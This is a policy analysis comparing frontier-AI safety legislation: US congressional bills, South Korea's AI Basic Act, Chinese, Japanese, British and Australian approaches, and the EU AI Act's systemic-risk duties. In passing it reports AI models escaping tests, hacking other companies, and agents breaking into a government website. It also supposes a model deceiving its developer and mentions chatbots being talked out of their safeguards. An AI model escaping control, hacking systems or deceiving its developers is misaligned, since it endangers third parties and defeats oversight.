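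### The main proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Harm it addresses | Models covered | Before release | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 10^26 operations | Safety framework; audits by licensed outside bodies | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
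| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July) | The same, from a single incident | More than 10^26 operations | Framework that meets federal minimums; transparency report; government can suspend a model | Blocks laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate draft (September) | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Duty of care; government can block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
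| Anthropic's draft (October) | Catastrophic risk | Frontier models | Outside evaluation; government must ask a court to block a model | Overrides state frontier laws and state orders suspending models |
| SAFE AI Act (House outline, November) | Serious dangers from frontier models | Frontier models | Framework; outside checks; emergency power to stop a model | Keeps stronger state laws |

Another bill before Congress would give an AI Safety Board 45 days of access to a model. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a separate framework.

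None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Only part of it concerns catastrophic risk, and much of the rest deals with jobs, education and research.

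The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined catastrophic risk with the same numbers as the state laws but left out the words "single incident," so the combined damage from many small frauds could have counted. The draft also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than any state does, including any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures." Read literally, that definition could cover every successful attempt to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards. This happens constantly, so the government might have received more reports than it could read.

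A bipartisan draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers.

The dispute was mostly about preemption. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said these included a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. The office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized," but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal rules instead of their states' own.

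### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, now numbered H.R. 9925, that deals only with frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident rule and otherwise closely follows the state definition of catastrophic risk. Its one important addition is to count a model's help with a *cyber* weapon that is not publicly available. An attack directed by a human hacker, which SB 53's definition may leave out, could therefore count if the model helped build the weapon.

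Its list of critical safety incidents is also wider than the states' list. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. They would have 72 hours to report an incident. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates:

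- a *frontier developer* has started training a model above 10^26 operations
- a *large* one also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending
- a *very large* one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending

A laboratory that earns $20 million a year but has spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under this bill but not under the state laws. Conversely, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI in three years is large in California but would not be under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* expresses hope that the public register of large developers will reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, a secretive and highly valued start-up. It may not, because a company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory with nothing to sell would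 stay in the lowest tier.

Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers would also register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. The audit clause repeats much of the Illinois Act almost word for word, though it also entitles the auditor to access to "personnel" and "systems."

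The framework rules are stricter than those of any state. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. Federal officials could, for example, require every company to specify in its framework which test results would lead it to withhold a model.

Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that ignored its framework for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. Unlike in California, even the smallest frontier developers could be fined.

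### Judging whether a model is safe enough

Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. While the auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, the IVO would assess whether those promises and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally. It would report to the government at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

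It applies a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits, and the IVO thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will contribute to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails.

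Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite answers about the same model. The test also lets profits and customer benefits offset a danger to people who never use the model. Still, this bill at least requires someone outside the company to write down an answer, whereas SB 1047 would have left courts to decide what risk was "unreasonable" without a formula.

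The developer chooses and pays its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. The main protection is that the Under Secretary must be able to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Injured people would have little recourse against the IVO, since the bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

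Very large developers do not need an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients, so the duty never begins if no organization qualifies. For this reason, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking itself at first and hand it over only as a private industry develops.

### The power to suspend a model

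The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law gives officials this power. The Act does not require approval before release.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding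 of imminent risk.

Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for over a month before a judge considered whether the government had good grounds. The company could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

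An order would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. If the weights were already public, unrelated users could probably keep running their copies.

This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would leave officials with no other way to restrict a model in an emergency that the procedure did not fit.

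### How far its preemption reaches

The FRONTIER Act would block state rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, rather than all state rules on AI development. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the act's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions."

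Those three areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names all three laws as targets. The bill's wording is less clear, because it bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations," and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since the clause does not mention them. Their survival matters because the bill, unlike the June draft, has no whistleblower section.

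The clause would block California's November 2026 proposals to require independent testers and wider incident reports. The state's proposals for mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdowns do not clearly fit any of the three areas, so a court would probably have to decide whether California could adopt them.

The preemption also covers more developers than most of the federal duties do. Most of those duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the clause stops states from requiring catastrophic-risk disclosures from the developer of any AI model. DeepSeek would have no federal duties for V4-Pro, which was trained with about 10^25 operations, and no state could impose any in the preempted areas. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill allows regulations to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it. The threshold should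 be able to fall, because more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with less computation.

The bill's timing would also leave a gap in enforcement. Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states would lose the power to enforce frameworks that day, and no federal framework would be due until March 1, 2028. The federal system for incident reports might not exist until late August 2027. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year neither the states nor the federal government could fine them under these laws for breaking one. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

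### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senate negotiators have considered going further than the House. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. This resembles SB 1047's approach but adds an agency that could act before harm occurs.

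The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In September they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Without a text, it is unclear whether injured people could sue under the duty of care or only the government could, which would largely determine how much the duty would cost a careless company.

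Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, gives the government less power than either. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

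To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the government's case would rest on it, but the one-sided instruction could still change the outcome of a close case.

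The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge early, because an official who can switch off a company's product for 45 days can also use that power to punish a company the administration dislikes. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But a court new to a technical dispute may need weeks to understand it, and an imminent catastrophe may not leave that much time. The FRONTIER Act's sequence of a short order, a quick hearing and then a court seems a better compromise, though it would be stronger if a judge could review the provisional order within days.

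Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

The sponsors mainly argue that preemption would make regulation simpler. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan said the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." Technology companies and Trump administration officials also favor preemption, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

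Replacing the three state laws with a national law would bring modest savings today because the state laws are so similar. The case for a national law would be stronger if the state laws became less alike, as they would if California adopted its own safety standards and shutdown rules. A national law would also cover people in the 47 states without a frontier law, and federal agencies know more than any state about weapons and foreign intelligence services.

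Opponents reply that Congress would replace laws that states can improve with a federal law that may stay unchanged for years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft turned the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts." Some conservatives also object, including Republican representative Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter."

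Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much. The FRONTIER Act answers part of that criticism by narrowing its preemption clause. Purser's later comment on Anthropic's draft suggests that if Congress preempts state safety laws, the federal rules should be able to "evolve in time." The FRONTIER Act meets this standard for frameworks, which officials can update every year, but not for the computing threshold.

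Some advocates of a national rule would adopt California's SB 53 as the federal standard. ARI argued in 2025 that SB 53 was too weak for this, mainly because it does not require audits. A federal copy of SB 53 that preempted state laws would also have blocked the audits Illinois has since required. This objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which adds audits, minimum standards and emergency orders.

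OpenAI has promoted a different route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism," in which large states adopt similar laws first and Congress then builds on them. CSIS likewise sees the states' more modest laws as a possible blueprint for a federal framework. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence that this can work, since it takes its definitions from California, its registration rules from New York and its audits from Illinois. But this history is also a reason to let states keep passing their own laws. If Congress had made SB 53 the only permitted law in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits, and the federal bill might not contain them.

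The SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer outlined in November with Republican Celeste Maloy, would let states go further than federal law. In a press release, Jacobs alluded to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, and called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

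A federal minimum would avoid the gaps in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, because state laws would stay in force until something stronger applied. It may be harder to pass, though, because it would not give companies the single rulebook they want. A federal law could also split responsibility between federal and state governments, for example by requiring companies to send incident reports to one federal office while letting states set stricter safety duties. SB 53 already lets California accept a comparable federal standard for incident reports in place of its own.

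## National rules in South Korea, China, Japan and the United Kingdom

Of these four countries, only South Korea has a statute with safety duties specific to the largest AI models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53. China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public, Japan has a law that promotes AI and carries no penalties, and the United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute.

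### Which models South Korea covers

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after a committee merged many competing AI bills. Much of the Act promotes the industry through data centers, training data and help for start-ups. Its regulations have three tracks: rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, labels for AI-generated content, and safety duties for the most powerful systems. Only the third track resembles the American frontier laws. Article 32 sets out these safety duties and leaves the computing threshold to a presidential decree.

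According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Korean law firm, Article 32 and the decree apply to a system that meets three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total
- it applies cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights

Other accounts, including Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, add life and physical safety to the last condition. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, chose 10^26 partly because the United States already used that figure. Unlike the American state laws, the Korean rules cover a model above the threshold only if it also meets the other two conditions. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at a tenth of the Korean figure.

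A developer can calculate in advance whether a model meets the first condition, but has to use judgment for the other two. The meaning of "cutting-edge" presumably changes as the industry advances, so a model that qualifies in 2026 might not qualify in 2029, even though it could do just as much damage. The condition about effects is somewhat circular, because a developer has to judge whether its model could do widespread harm before it knows whether the law requires it to assess the model's risks. A company that has tested its model very little will find it easier to conclude that the model couldn't do such harm.

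The Act lets companies ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. The list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes no similar procedure for the largest models.

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. There appears to have been no public announcement since then that any model does. Many strong models are probably excluded by the computing-power threshold alone, as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were. For any model above the threshold, whether it met the criteria would depend on the two vaguer conditions.

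The EU's and California's rules already applied, so the safety duties that officials described as a world first were at most the first in a national law.

### No definition of catastrophic harm

The Act does not appear to define catastrophic harm. The third condition comes closest, but it specifies no number of deaths or amount of damage. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports the ministry's explanation that the safety duty is meant to prevent major damage if a highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. A court or an official could use that purpose to interpret the condition, but the condition covers much more than loss of control.

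The reference to fundamental rights also makes the South Korean definition wider than the American ones. If a very large model systematically exposed the private medical records of millions of people, the event would probably not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because nobody would have died and the direct property damage might be small. In South Korea, the risk of such an event might be enough to bring the model under Article 32.

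*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), written by the technology think tank ITIF while the decree was still a draft, called compute thresholds "blunt" and criticized the Act for relying on paperwork instead of judging how systems perform. Under the final decree, computing power alone does not trigger the duties. This partly answers the first objection, but it leaves developers less certain whether the duties apply to them.

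### What a developer must do

A developer whose model meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The EU AI Act also imposes a duty to mitigate risks.

Eichen's account of these duties is the most detailed, but it combines the decree with the ministry's guidelines and describes both as interpretive. Presidential decrees are binding in South Korea, while the guidelines are not, so some of the details below may be ministry advice that companies need not follow.

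To identify risks, the developer draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It updates its written findings every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses how severe and how likely each risk is. More serious risks need higher-level approval before the developer settles on a plan to reduce them. After carrying out the plan, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether it worked, since a safeguard that seems sound when planned can fail when someone attacks it.

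An incident is an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Eichen's examples include loss of control, physical harm, illegal outputs and leaks of personal data. The last two would not be critical safety incidents in California. The developer must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, report on its initial response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days.

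The developer must also file documents on its risk program and incident system within three months of determining whether a model meets the criteria. It must file again within a month if a later change raises the risk or if it discovers a new risk. Because the three months run from the developer's own determination, a developer that delays the determination may also delay the filing.

In South Korea, the duties fall on the company that trained the model, but another company can take them on by changing the model substantially, such as by retraining at least a third of its parameters or fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks. SB 1047 instead set the threshold by the computing power and cost of the fine-tuning. The Korean approach is better suited to covering cheap changes that make a model more dangerous, though it is harder to apply.

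Foreign developers have the same duties if their AI affects the Korean market or users there. A company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million), or more than a million daily Korean users. The representative files the safety documents. A large American developer would therefore struggle to argue that it was outside the ministry's jurisdiction. Systems built solely for defense or national security are exempt.

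### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), or 0.004% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. As Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32, inspect the company's premises and demand data. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to stop and correct it. The company risks a fine only if it disobeys that order.

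The inspections and orders are therefore the stronger part of enforcement. An order might require a developer to carry out a risk assessment it had skipped. It is less clear whether the ministry could also order the developer to withdraw the model until the assessment was complete, since the breach would be the missing assessment rather than the model's availability.

The developer's duties already apply, but the ministry intends to use these powers very little for now. It has announced a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, and officials told reporters they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. Shin & Kim include corrective orders in the grace period, while Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them. Both can be right, because the ministry has promised restraint but keeps its legal power to issue the orders.

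The grace period has an exception for extremely serious cases, such as those involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. This is awkward for a law meant to prevent disasters, since during the grace period the ministry would normally investigate only after the harm had happened. Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry official responsible for AI policy, defended the law as a starting point that passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

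That discussion has led to a series of proposed amendments. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. One, from the conservative lawmaker Kim Sung-won and others, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the current law contains only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks separate safety management for dangerous models. Their argument overlooks Article 32, but they have a point in practice if Article 32 covers no model. Designation would also let officials act on a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Another bill would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do. The three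 conditions were still in place in mid-November.

### China

China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers AI to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a company registers its model with the regulator before opening a chatbot to the public. Regulators can order a violating provider to suspend its service, a more serious penalty than South Korea's fine.

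The assessment focuses on the content a model generates. The national standard that companies use for it, GB/T 45654-2025, deals largely with political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A model could answer all the political questions acceptably and still be able to help someone hack a power grid. The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a dangerous model kept for internal use needs no assessment under them.

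China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards body published in September 2025 under the regulator's guidance, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of advanced systems. The safeguards it recommends are not binding. A binding amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, and commits the state to improving AI ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment gives regulators a basis for future rules on extreme risks but does not itself require developers to test for them.

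China therefore has more control over the release of a chatbot than any American state, but its law is much less specific about the dangers that SB 53 lists. The regulator could probably use its existing powers to hold back a model that alarmed it. However, China has no published rule requiring developers to look for those dangers.

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and called for a national AI plan. Companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and respond with guidance or advice.

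Japan's law has no penalties and no computing threshold. If a developer's tests suggested that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, officials could advise the company to delay the release, but the law would not let them order a delay. Other Japanese laws, such as those on crime and personal data, still apply, mostly after something has gone wrong. This approach depends on companies taking official advice seriously. It may work reasonably well with domestic firms that regularly deal with the government, and less well with a foreign developer that wants to release a model quickly.

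### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, although it has one of the strongest public bodies for testing frontier models. The AI Security Institute examines leading models, often before release, by agreement with the companies. It can report its findings to ministers and the public, but it cannot block a release or require a developer to hand over a model.

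A British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

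This order makes some sense because most frontier developers are based abroad, and a shared standard would reach more of them. But principles bind a developer only once a country turns them into law, and G20 negotiations could take years. In the meantime, Britain could legislate on matters unlikely to conflict with a later agreement, such as giving the institute a legal right to test models.

Australia has chosen to legislate sooner. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, describes a plan announced in November to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers and to create a dedicated regulator. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that AI agents had broken into a government website, and the government thought the company had disclosed too little. The government has not yet decided which models the law will cover or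 when it will take effect.

### Covering large models without a casualty figure

South Korea's Act places duties on the largest models without specifying how many deaths or how much damage make a catastrophe. This spares officials some arbitrary distinctions, such as treating 51 serious injuries differently from 50. It also lets them consider harms that are hard to count.

The missing figure matters more in South Korea than in California because the likelihood of widespread harm helps determine whether the South Korean law covers a model at all. A developer that disagrees with the ministry about the meaning of "widespread and significant" can therefore dispute every duty under Article 32 at once. The ministry could reduce that problem by publishing examples of models that meet the condition, but this is harder because it does not think any exist.

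## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for systemic risks and reduce them. The rules are in Articles 51 to 56, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a model and places it on the market.

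### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model, and its duties have little to do with catastrophic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

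Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. These duties depend on the model rather than the company's size, so a start-up with no revenue has all of them if its model qualifies. Under the US state laws, the same start-up would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer.

### What counts as a systemic risk

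Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the companies and users that depend on a model).

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after a rival releases a better model, but it may no longer meet the definition. The computing threshold largely solves this problem, because a model whose training computation exceeds the threshold will continue to exceed it unless the Commission raises it.

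The "impact on the market" test is not purely economic, because the impact can come either from the models' reach or from their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The condition that a risk can spread across the value chain fits some dangers better than others. It fits a flaw that leaks private data from a popular model, since every product built on that model may inherit the flaw, but the risk from a terrorist getting help from a chatbot does not obviously spread in this way.

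The drafters evidently meant to include the terrorist, because recital 110 mentions weapons. Recitals are explanatory statements at the front of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The examples in recital 110 include:

- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health
- lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
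- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models
- interference with critical infrastructure through tools that a model controls
- discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy or democratic processes

A model that flooded an election with false news could therefore pose a systemic risk without threatening anyone's life. The recital also lists factors that increase risk, including a model's autonomy, how its provider releases it, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

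The definition and the recital set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a provider cannot dismiss a danger just because it would probably kill only 40 people. The closest they come to giving a scale is the recital's mention of a chain reaction that harms up to a whole city, community or field of activity. The Act defines risk in general as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a provider also cannot dismiss an unlikely danger without considering how severe it would be.

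Two careful companies could still disagree about which impacts are "significant." In South Korea, similarly unclear wording allows a developer to dispute whether the law covers its model. This is less of a problem in the EU, where a calculation usually determines whether a model is covered.

### How a model gets into the upper tier

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

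The first route usually starts with a calculation of the model's training compute. If training used more than 10^25 operations in total, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met." Suppose a company plans to train a model for 60 days on 16,384 H100s at 40% of peak speed. The run will use about 3.4 × 10^25 operations and pass the threshold around day 18. But the company can calculate this from its plans, so its two weeks would normally start before training does.

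The provider can contest the classification by arguing, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model on poor data might submit test results showing that it is far weaker than the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The duties presumably apply in the meantime, since Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition.

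Under the second route, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the computing power used for training. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, they also include the quality or size of the training data and the number of business and end users. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive, which matters for AI agents.

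The EU's threshold is less of a weakness than the American one because the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. The simple formula puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro just below 10^25 operations. Even if a full count confirmed that, the Commission could designate the model if tests showed that it was as capable as the leading models. The US state laws give no official this power. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

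The Commission can also change the threshold when changes in technology require it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, or six if either extends the period. As of late July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

### Placing a model on the market

The duties apply only if a provider places its model on the market. Article 3 defines this as making the model available in the EU for the first time, which means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity," whether or not anyone pays. This includes paid access through an API, which connects other companies' software to the model, and free downloads that a company releases as part of its business.

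The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that recital 97 also covers a model that a provider builds into its own system and then offers to others. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by selling access to a chatbot instead of the underlying model.

The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 2(8) contains a similar exclusion. Read alone, these clauses would leave a model outside the Act until its release.

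Other parts of the text make that reading difficult. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development." The most natural way to reconcile these provisions is to conclude that a company planning to release a model must start complying during development, but a model that is never released is exempt.

A finished model that a company uses every day but never offers to anyone is harder to classify. Using it to write the company's own software is arguably neither research on the model nor a release. Under Recital 97, some purely internal uses are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This supports covering internally used models with systemic risk, although a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The Hugging Face break-in later made this a practical dispute.

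The Commission's guidelines give its view of such questions. They are not legally binding, as its *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees should expect to defend its reading in court.

### The four duties in Article 55

**Evaluation.** Under Article 55, a provider must evaluate its model with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art." As part of this, it must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Recital 114 calls for evaluation especially before the model first goes on the market. It allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate," so the Act does not always require outside testers. The state-of-the-art standard still rules out some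 weak tests. A multiple-choice quiz might satisfy an Illinois auditor if the company's framework promised nothing more, but it would probably fall short in the EU if much better tests existed.

The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks. The duty continues after release, as people find new ways to misuse the model. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain or require the Commission's permission for a release, so the provider first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission may later reject that judgment.

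**Incident reporting.** The provider must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must include possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
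- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable. Near misses generally do not count, so if a model deceives its developer and the developer catches it in time, the developer may not have to report it. Article 55 requires the report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours or days.

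**Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorized releases, theft and ways around safety measures. It suggests securing the model's weights, algorithms, servers and data. For an open-weight model, protection against theft matters mainly before release.

These duties are general, but the EU's Code of Practice, which most large developers have signed, describes specific ways to meet them. Providers can also rely on harmonized European standards once they exist. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance," according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Commission must keep confidential any information it obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets.

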